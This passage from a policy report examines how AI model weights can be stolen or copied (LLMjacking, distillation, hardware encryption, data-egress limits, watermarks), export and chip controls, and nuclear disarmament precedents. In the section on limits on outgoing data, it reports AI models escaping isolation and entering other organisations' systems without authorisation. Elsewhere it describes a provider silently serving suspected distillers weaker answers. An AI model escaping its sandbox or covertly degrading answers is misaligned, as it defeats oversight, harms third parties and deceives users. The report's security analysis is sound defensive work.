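The incident shows that criminals can reach private weights at a well-funded AI company, since investors had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion three months earlier. However, the incident was not the theft of a frontier model. The unfinished weights belonged to a few of Fireworks' customers, and many of the models the company runs are open-weight.

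The intruders seem to have wanted access to language models rather than the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access and sell it. Google investigators saw victims run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). For a gang without chips, a stolen login may be more useful than stolen weights because it also gives access to the computers that run the model.

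Foreign companies can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, but securing the weights does not prevent it. A developer has to limit or monitor customers' requests, and RAND's SL3 caps the number of requests from one set of credentials.

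The absence of publicly known thefts is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 30% suspicion that a state has stolen a particular model, and thinks such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the suspicion only to about 28%. If the chance of the theft becoming public were 80%, hearing nothing should lower it to about 8%.

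The higher figure may be reasonable for thieves who want to publish the weights or sell them widely, but the lower one fits states better. RAND reports that most persistent, state-backed intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew about had never become public. The public record is therefore some evidence that criminals have not stolen and released a frontier model, but very little evidence that no state has stolen one.

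### Encryption that ties weights to particular hardware

Encryption can make a stolen copy useless if the thief doesn't also get the key. RAND expects companies to encrypt weights even at SL1, although only as a best effort. But ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the server must decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the server while they are decrypted can read them from its memory.

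Confidential computing is designed to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that other software on the machine, and even its administrator, cannot read. The developer's system releases the decryption key only after the chip has used a secret built in by its manufacturer to show that it is genuine and running approved software. Someone who copies the file from a disk gets scrambled data that will not run on other hardware.

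Confidential computing protects the weights from many remote intruders and from dishonest staff at a cloud company. It works less well against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from such systems using a device that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to the server's memory. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights, and confidential computing doesn't protect any unencrypted copies that researchers use elsewhere in the company.

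Nvidia has sold AI chips that support confidential computing since its H100 generation, so companies can already buy the hardware. They then have to adapt their software, manage the keys and accept some loss of speed. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, which suggests they thought there was still much to do.

A thief can keep an encrypted copy of the weights and hope the key leaks. If that takes two years, open-weight models will probably have overtaken the stolen one, so the encryption will have been useful even though it eventually failed.

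### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would be a specialised, tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and never outputs them. Banks already protect their encryption keys in a similar way, keeping them in sealed boxes that can use a key to sign or decrypt messages without revealing it. Some of these boxes erase the key if anyone opens the case.

Model weights are much harder to seal inside a secure hardware module than encryption keys are. A key usually takes up less than a kilobyte, whereas a frontier model takes up a terabyte or more and may need dozens of chips to run. Those chips need power, cooling and repairs, and engineers would have to maintain them without getting access to the weights. A working module would stop an attacker who controlled all the ordinary software around it from stealing the weights, and would probably stop most dishonest employees too.

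The module is still mainly a proposal. Gekker and colleagues write of the need to design and build one, and their experts ranked it eighth in importance. Neither the module nor confidential computing ranked among the top six for value for money. The top six were less ambitious projects, such as a shared library of security tools and incident response plans.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large files, so a developer can also make them harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the place where they are stored. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that enforces this limit. Because the limit is in the hardware, an intruder who has taken over the servers can't raise it.

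Suppose a text service has 100 million users and sends out 3 terabytes a day, a figure based on Brown and colleagues' assumptions. The company divides this traffic evenly among 1,000 groups of servers and separately limits how much data each group can send. Each group normally sends 3 gigabytes a day, and its limit is 6 gigabytes to leave room for busy periods. An intruder in one group could then smuggle out at most 3 gigabytes a day.

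| Theft of a 2-terabyte model | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Through one group, uncompressed | 667 days |
| Through one group, compressed 16-fold | 42 days |
| Through all 1,000 groups at once, uncompressed | 16 hours |

The limit on outbound data is very effective against an intruder with access to one part of the system, but nearly useless against one with access to all of it. The company therefore also has to monitor the total data leaving the system and make it difficult to move between groups of servers. Compression weakens the protection too, if a frontier model loses as little performance from it as a small model did.

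Limiters are among the more mature of these defences, because their basic technology is ordinary network equipment. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. The main drawback is inconvenience. Engineers often have good reasons to move a whole model, for instance to a new data centre, and a thief could exploit any exception made for them. A limiter also can't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

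Recent accidents show that companies sometimes fail to control what leaves their systems, even when the stakes are clear. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, and the model was behind a breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and a company may protect its weights far better than its test environments. But the incidents are a reason to prefer limits that software can't change and to treat a capable model as a possible insider threat.

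### Forensic watermarks

A developer can add a forensic watermark to its model by making tiny changes to the weights, different for each copy, that barely affect how the model works. This doesn't prevent theft, but if a copy turns up in public, the developer can look for the changes and find out whose copy it was, as Mistral may have done with Miqu.

Putting a different hidden mark in each copy of the weights costs very little, and it can deter a customer or employee who knows that the developer could trace a leak back to them. It is much less useful against a state that keeps its copy secret. A skilled thief may also be able to damage the mark by compressing the model or training it a little further. Two thieves with different copies could look for the marks by comparing the copies and seeing where the numbers differ.

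The method has had at least one practical use, but a mark may not survive a determined attempt to remove it. Marking is best suited to weights that a developer shares with legitimate partners.

### Every extra site adds risk

One of the 38 routes to theft that RAND lists is through less secure extra copies of sensitive data. A company may have copies of a model where it trains the model, where researchers study it, where employees use it and where the public service runs. It may also place copies on the premises of customers that run the model themselves. Each of these places has its own staff, suppliers, buildings and software.

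If the chance of a theft at each site is 1% a year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% a year with ten sites and 39% with fifty. Real sites are not fully independent, because one flaw in shared software may expose all of them. They also differ in security. If nine sites each have a risk of 0.1% a year and the tenth has a risk of 5%, the chance of at least one theft is almost 6%, and most of that risk comes from the tenth site.

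The second breach at Fireworks began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day, as Greig describes, they went through that company to reach the machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks to analyse how its customers used AI, then had to warn some of those customers, who were three steps removed from the cloud company.

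RAND's remedy begins at SL2, where a company tracks every copy of its weights and gathers the copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Limiting the number of systems conflicts with offering fast service on several continents and selling models through other companies' clouds. Deliveries to governments, such as OpenAI's to Los Alamos, add more sites.

### Whether any company can keep out a state

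Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can keep out the most capable states, and the history of espionage largely supports them. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. An attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses, so the defender has to guard against all 38 known routes of attack and others that nobody has described. States have sometimes used new methods for years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

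States also have far more resources than any company's security team. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Developing a way into a popular browser may cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can use it on another target for much less. A company therefore can't protect itself just by making an attack cost more than the model is worth.

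Others, including Aschenbrenner, think strong protection is achievable at a high price. RAND partly supports this view, since it considers weights easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. Most people who use a model need only its answers, so a developer can put the weights behind a narrow interface.

Gekker and colleagues write that no company can address the threat from states on its own. They want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers with the companies, help to vet employees, and pay for protection that makes no commercial sense. The experts they consulted gave first place to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests they didn't expect technical defences to be enough. The work is not independent of RAND's, since Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both.

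Part of the disagreement is about which model a company is trying to protect. A company could keep an unreleased research model in one building, off the internet, with a few dozen vetted users. That would be expensive and would slow the research down, but it is roughly how governments protect other secrets. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people from data centres around the world is much harder to protect, and nobody has shown that a company could run such a service at SL5.

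People also disagree about what counts as success. Delaying a theft by a year may preserve most of the advantage a model gives, but a company has to do this for every new model.

For now, a government would be unwise to assume that a widely used model is safe from a rival state that makes stealing it a priority. SL3 and SL4 are still worth their cost, because they would keep out gangs, terrorists and most of the world's intelligence services. Gangs and terrorists are also more likely than a major power to sell or spread the weights.

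## Nonproliferation when the item is a file

No company can promise to keep its weights from a determined state, so governments have reason to want controls that still help after a theft. Nuclear nonproliferation is the obvious precedent. The argument from copying, that nonproliferation will fail for AI because states designed it for physical material, is true of only some parts of the nuclear system. Other parts would work on anything scarce and hard to make, including AI chips.

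### Promises, accounts and inspectors

The nuclear system starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. States could make the same kind of promise about AI models if they could agree on which models it covered.

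The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise using material accountancy, which is close to ordinary bookkeeping. A plant records how much plutonium it had at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Inspectors compare the result with what they measure. If the plant began with 100 kilograms, received 40 and shipped 30, it should have 110. If the inspectors find 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

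Some discrepancy is normal, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The agency therefore works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If plutonium could go into a weapon with little further processing, inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month.

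Accountancy has limits even for plutonium. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also use cameras and seals. Accounts cover only what a state declares. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they visited. Since 1997 the agency has asked states to accept a further agreement, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work.

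Export controls make it harder to build the plants. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, agree on which equipment they should sell only under certain conditions. The countries set up the group after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. These controls help because few companies make the equipment and it has to be physically shipped across a border.

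| Nuclear control | What it depends on | Does it work for weights? | Does it work for AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty promise | A clear definition of the banned item | Possibly | Possibly |
| Material accountancy | Units that inspectors can measure and that leave a gap when someone takes them | No | Yes, for chips that the owner declares |
| Inspection of production | Production in large, conspicuous plants | For training, but not for copying | Yes, because there are few factories |
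| Export controls | Few suppliers, and goods that travel physically | Only if the owner obeys the law | Partly, because people smuggle chips |

Accountancy does not work for weights. An inspector may find exactly the twelve copies of a model that a company declared, even though an employee made a thirteenth that morning. Inspectors also have no margin for error. Two missing kilograms of plutonium are well short of the "significant quantity" the IAEA thinks a bomb requires, but one complete copy of a model is enough to run it.

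### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Advanced AI chips have most of the properties that weights lack. Each is a separate object, very few companies can make one, and removing it from a data centre leaves an empty slot. Hendrycks and colleagues add that chips largely determine how capable a developer's models are, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and models' scores on standard tests.

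Under their plan, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Companies with a good record could get exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres to confirm the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to prevent secret resale.

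Unlike uranium, chips can help to enforce the rules. A chip can exchange signals with several computers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if a computer receives a reply within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away. Measurements from several computers would show roughly which country the chip was in, and its built-in software could disable it if it was in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation. They expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

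Smuggling is already a problem. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a senior American official who said in February 2026 that the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that China may not buy. Chinese laboratories have also rented chips through cloud companies in other countries and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. A location check would not catch either practice, because the chips stay where the seller was allowed to send them. When the US government blacklists a Chinese company, the company can set up a new subsidiary, and some have done so within weeks.

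The United States has also loosened and then tightened its policy on chip sales. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. On 16 November it announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A new restriction doesn't affect chips that buyers have already installed. The problem is milder than with weights, because a buyer can't copy an H200 and will eventually need to replace it.

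Efficiency gains are harder to deal with. Panda objected to the nuclear comparison because nobody can name an amount of compute equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Even if someone could, better methods would soon make the figure out of date. At the pace of recent years, inspectors who began by watching everyone with at least 8,000 chips would have to watch everyone with at least 1,000 two years later to cover the same capability. Moonshot says that design changes alone made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite doesn't answer this objection, because it suggests only that more compute makes a better model, not that a model of today's quality will always need as much compute.

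Theft also weakens chip controls, because they mainly make training difficult and a stolen model is already trained. Inspectors would probably not notice a gang running a stolen model on one or two servers, though the thousands of chips needed for large-scale use are much harder to hide.

Chip controls may still be useful even though some chips get past them. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%. American companies would probably have led without the controls, so the controls can't account for the whole difference. But chip controls don't have to be nearly as strict as plutonium controls. Eight kilograms of smuggled plutonium might be enough for a bomb, while eight H200s don't have enough memory to hold a model the size of Kimi K3.

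### Export law and model weights

Governments have also tried to control AI models directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published a rule that created the first export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta had used a little over a third of that to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

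The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of allowing such models outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because the department reasoned that nobody would bother to divert them. This was sensible, but it meant that each time a company published a stronger model, the rule would stop covering all the closed models below it.

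On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so there is no record of how well it would have worked. It would have done more to restrain owners than thieves, because a foreign intelligence service stealing weights would not apply for a licence. A licence requirement can stop a law-abiding company from sending its weights to a risky country, and it gives prosecutors another charge to bring against an employee who smuggles them out.

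The Commerce Department relied on other powers when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

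Mayer Brown considers this use of the law unprecedented. The January 2025 rule applied to weights, but the June directive covered the model itself and treated a foreigner's use of it over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The directive also required a licence for every foreigner, partly on the basis of a provision about a few countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the department revoked it soon after the case began.

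Whatever its legal merits, an order about access is easier to enforce than one about copies, as Anthropic's quick compliance showed.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is nearly the reverse of the American directive, which dealt only with access. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

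Like the American rule of January 2025, the Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But the draft also provides for simplified licensing of open-source exports, which could give Beijing some say over future releases. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a Chinese decision to hold one back would probably slow the spread of AI more than any American rule about weights.

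### Distillation

A company can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI can't take back those examples any more than it could take back stolen weights, and researchers can reuse them to train the next model.

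In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned some accounts, others replaced them within hours. In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

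On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made the fullest version of the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and the methods. By their account, the companies sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

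Chinese officials rejected these accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's progress in AI came from its own strength and self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations against particular companies. Officials had been more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property,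 AsiaOne reports.

Moonshot had already denied one of the main allegations, that it used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, who joked in July that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The timing is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, because nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. But it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, since Fable had also been available for three days in June and a developer can add another model's answers late in training.

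Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said that K3's improvement came from original design work, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The newspaper also noted that Dean Ball of OpenAI had criticised K3 but accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Other researchers saw no evidence for the US accusation of IP theft, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

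The agencies' advisory is unusually specific, but some of its details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates for the distillation are wrong. This mistake doesn't discredit the whole advisory, since Anthropic and OpenAI had separately reported the same kind of activity.

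It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign adds to a model.

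Distillation is a weaker route to a model's abilities than theft. A company that distills a model gets selected skills instead of everything in the weights, and it still needs chips to train and run its own model. But because of distillation, guarding the file is not enough to keep a capability from spreading. Chinese military researchers, for example, have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

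Just Security doubts that AI companies can stop distillation by themselves, since a Chinese laboratory loses very little when they catch it. It proposes that the US government restrict exports to the Chinese companies involved, then add financial sanctions, and cut them off completely if they continue. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures", and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't easily replace.

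### A plan aimed at terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips with uranium, but its nonproliferation plan targets only terrorists and small hostile states, which are less predictable than the superpowers. The plan would track chips, secure model weights and put safeguards on models that the public can use. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the superpowers to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

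Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured well enough to stop a well-resourced terrorist group, or an employee who believes AI should be free to everyone. Governments would help companies vet staff and would share what they know about hackers. States would also agree not to allow the release of models with certain abilities, such as those of an expert virologist, an agreement the paper compares to the international ban on biological weapons. Virologists could still use such abilities through a hosted service after the company had verified their identity.

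Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate because rivals have done so before. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material, since neither country would gain if terrorists got hold of it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Nunn–Lugar programme used American money to help secure that material. They think China has a similar interest in knowing where its chips are.

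Easy copying does less damage to this plan than to one that tries to keep models from rival superpowers. The plan could still succeed if China stole a model, provided China guarded its copy. But it would be hard to sustain if anyone published an equally dangerous model, and Chinese companies have been publishing strong models within months of their American rivals. An agreement on virology models would therefore need China's support from the start.

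### The case against restricting access

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which appeared while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, argues against relying on controls like these. It says that restricting access lets a few companies and government agencies decide who may use the best models. It adds that restrictions can push other countries toward Chinese AI, since those countries have seen that Washington may cut them off, and that restrictions take money and attention away from making computer systems harder to attack. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the agency responsible for much of that security work.

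Controls on distillation show how this power can affect ordinary users. When Anthropic released Fable 5, if a request looked like distillation, its system switched to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. In September the three agencies nevertheless recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That might well spoil a rival's training data, but honest researchers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

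The argument about diverted effort is less convincing. A government can license chips and pay for better cyber defences at the same time, and export controls did not force the administration to propose cutting CISA's budget. Delaying the spread of dangerous models would also allow time for repairs. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right. It objects mainly to restriction as a long-term plan, and its argument is about cyberattacks, not biological weapons.

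### What controls can still achieve

No government can keep a published model from people who have the hardware to run it, and no inspector can show that a company or state has no extra copy. Nonproliferation fails if it requires one or the other. The nuclear system has not met such a strict standard either, since Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs, but export controls and inspections made the work slower and more expensive.

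Controls on AI can still give defenders time to prepare. Chip restrictions slow a rival that has to train its own model, and limits on access slow one that relies on distillation.

Controls can also limit how many actors hold a model. Publication creates far more holders than a secret theft by one state, so it makes sense to put more effort into preventing publication than into stopping the most capable spies. It also makes sense to help a rival protect a dangerous model, even a stolen one, much as the United States helped Russia protect its plutonium.

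Chip controls are most useful for limiting large-scale use of a model, because they don't depend on keeping the file secret. A government that has stolen a model but is short of chips can't run more jobs by copying the file.

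## Nuclear rollback in South Africa, Libya and Ukraine

Controls on the spread of a weapon do not disarm the states that already have it. A few states have given up nuclear weapons or programmes, and three of these cases show how much outsiders could verify. South Africa dismantled bombs it had built itself. Libya abandoned a programme that had not yet produced a bomb, and Ukraine sent away weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory.

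### South Africa

South Africa began studying nuclear explosives in 1969, at first for use in mining. In 1974 its prime minister changed the aim to a small deterrent, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). When the government stopped production in November 1989, it had six completed devices and the uranium core of a seventh. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that each device contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb.

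F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, later told parliament that the ceasefire in Angola, the departure of Cuban troops and the end of the Cold War had made the deterrent unnecessary. Some suspect that his government also wanted to keep the bombs from the black-majority government that would probably follow it. On 26 February 1990 he ordered technicians to dismantle the devices and melt down the uranium. They finished returning the uranium to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

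The government did not say what the uranium had been for until 24 March 1993. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the treaty obliged South Africa to declare the material but not to explain its purpose. IAEA inspectors therefore spent 16 months checking uranium from a bomb programme that nobody had officially told them about. In an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL, one of them recalled that South Africa had presented the melted-down uranium as its opening inventory. After their experience in Iraq and North Korea, the inspectors wanted to know whether such a list was complete as well as correct.

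### How inspectors tested the uranium declaration

An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small stream with a higher concentration of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and a much larger stream of waste with a lower concentration. The plant does not create uranium-235, so the amount that goes in should equal the amount in the two streams, apart from small losses. If the plant's records show much more going in than coming out, someone may have hidden some of the product.

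The inspectors calculated this balance for the pilot plant, which had made the bomb uranium, and for a larger plant that made reactor fuel. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported discrepancies in both balances. The most likely explanation was inaccurate figures for the waste. The pilot plant's managers had measured their valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the waste, which was worth very little.

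A small error in measuring an enrichment plant's waste can cause a large error in its uranium accounts. Suppose a plant takes in natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and turns it into a product that is 90% uranium-235 and waste that is 0.3%. Each kilogram of product leaves about 217 kilograms of waste. If the staff misjudge the concentration in the waste by 0.02 percentage points, the accounts will be wrong by about 43 grams of uranium-235 for every kilogram of product. A plant that made 350 kilograms of product, roughly enough for seven South African devices, would have an unexplained difference of 15 kilograms, or about 30% of what one device needed.

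The inspectors therefore looked for other evidence. The Atomic Energy Corporation gave them records of transfers between plants, the hours each part of the pilot plant had run and, from 1980 on, the electricity it had used. A plant that had secretly made more uranium should have run for longer and used more power. The records agreed with one another and with the declared production. Luckily, many of them went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years.

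Over the following year the inspectors made four more visits and examined thousands of records, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant, and greatly reduced the discrepancy there. They also estimated how much bomb uranium the plant could have made while it ran, and the estimate matched the declaration. In September 1993 the IAEA considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent, but its report does not give the size of the remaining discrepancy. The agency had given the fuel plant lower priority, and Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, records that work on the fuel plant's output continued. According to Kelley, inspectors were still analysing some of the uranium waste in 2012.

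### Bombs that inspectors never saw

The weapons were harder to check because South Africa had already dismantled them. The inspectors compared serial numbers on the surviving parts with construction logbooks and with short handwritten lists made during dismantling. The numbers matched, but South Africa had kept no dismantling records for the first device, built for a possible demonstration, or for the experimental models. De Klerk had also ordered officials to destroy the programme's technical documents, and they finished the day before his announcement.

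Kelley's first lesson from the case is that a state should not destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it properly. The IAEA had mixed interests, because it also wanted the secrets gone. Its team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and sensitive parts, and three months later the archive records. The team counted a part as destroyed if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. Workers applied much the same rule to two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, filling them with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete.

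South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. It has used some of it to produce medical isotopes, under inspection, and a government minister confirmed that it still had a stockpile, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). With this uranium and its scientists' knowledge, South Africa could probably build a bomb faster than a country starting from nothing, but it would have to take the uranium from stores that inspectors measure.

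### Libya

Libya was much further from a bomb. In 1984 its officials first met A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and sold the technology abroad, but they thought his offer was too demanding for Libya at the time. By the late 1990s they were buying from his network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, and an order for 10,000 of a better model. Parts for that model began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but without rotors, the spinning cylinders that enrich the uranium.

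Libya also had about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. If all of it was natural uranium, it contained less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold for one bomb. Libya had imported more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, but it had no working plant to turn the concentrate into hexafluoride.

In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Kelley thinks Libya's leaders feared they might be next after the invasion of Iraq. They also wanted an end to sanctions and a return to the international oil market. People still disagree about whether the war or the long negotiations over sanctions mattered more.

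The United States removed the centrifuge equipment, the machine tools Libya had bought to make more centrifuges, and a large cylinder of uranium hexafluoride. Russia took back the fuel from a research reactor. Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, spent about 30 person-days looking for signs of work on a bomb and visited about 20 sites. Libya let them see nearly everything except political and financial documents, which might have exposed corruption. Some furnaces that could melt uranium stayed in Libya's missile factories. Once the United States and Britain had declared themselves satisfied, Libya quickly became less cooperative.

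The IAEA called some of Libya's statements "consistent" with its own findings and others "not inconsistent". It used the second label when it had too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. According to a report in Asharq Al-Awsat, boxes of documents on sensitive projects were missing, including one on a plant that could have produced 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Libya could not explain where they were.

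Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear warhead. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) identifies the warhead as a Chinese design, tested in 1966, that Pakistan had acquired in the early 1980s. Albright writes that Libya bought the plans from Khan, while Libya described them as an unsolicited gift. Western intelligence agencies had not known that Libya had the plans. The two engineers had one day to study the drawings before the drawings were sent to the United States for safekeeping.

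The engineers used that day to list the machines and explosives Libya would need to build the warhead, and then searched for those. This was sensible, because they had no way to search for a photocopy of the design. Libya had never enriched any uranium, and its imported reactor fuel was going back to Russia, so it could have made little immediate use of a hidden copy. But someone else might have been able to use one, and Khan's network had also left bomb designs in other places.

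### The Tinner files

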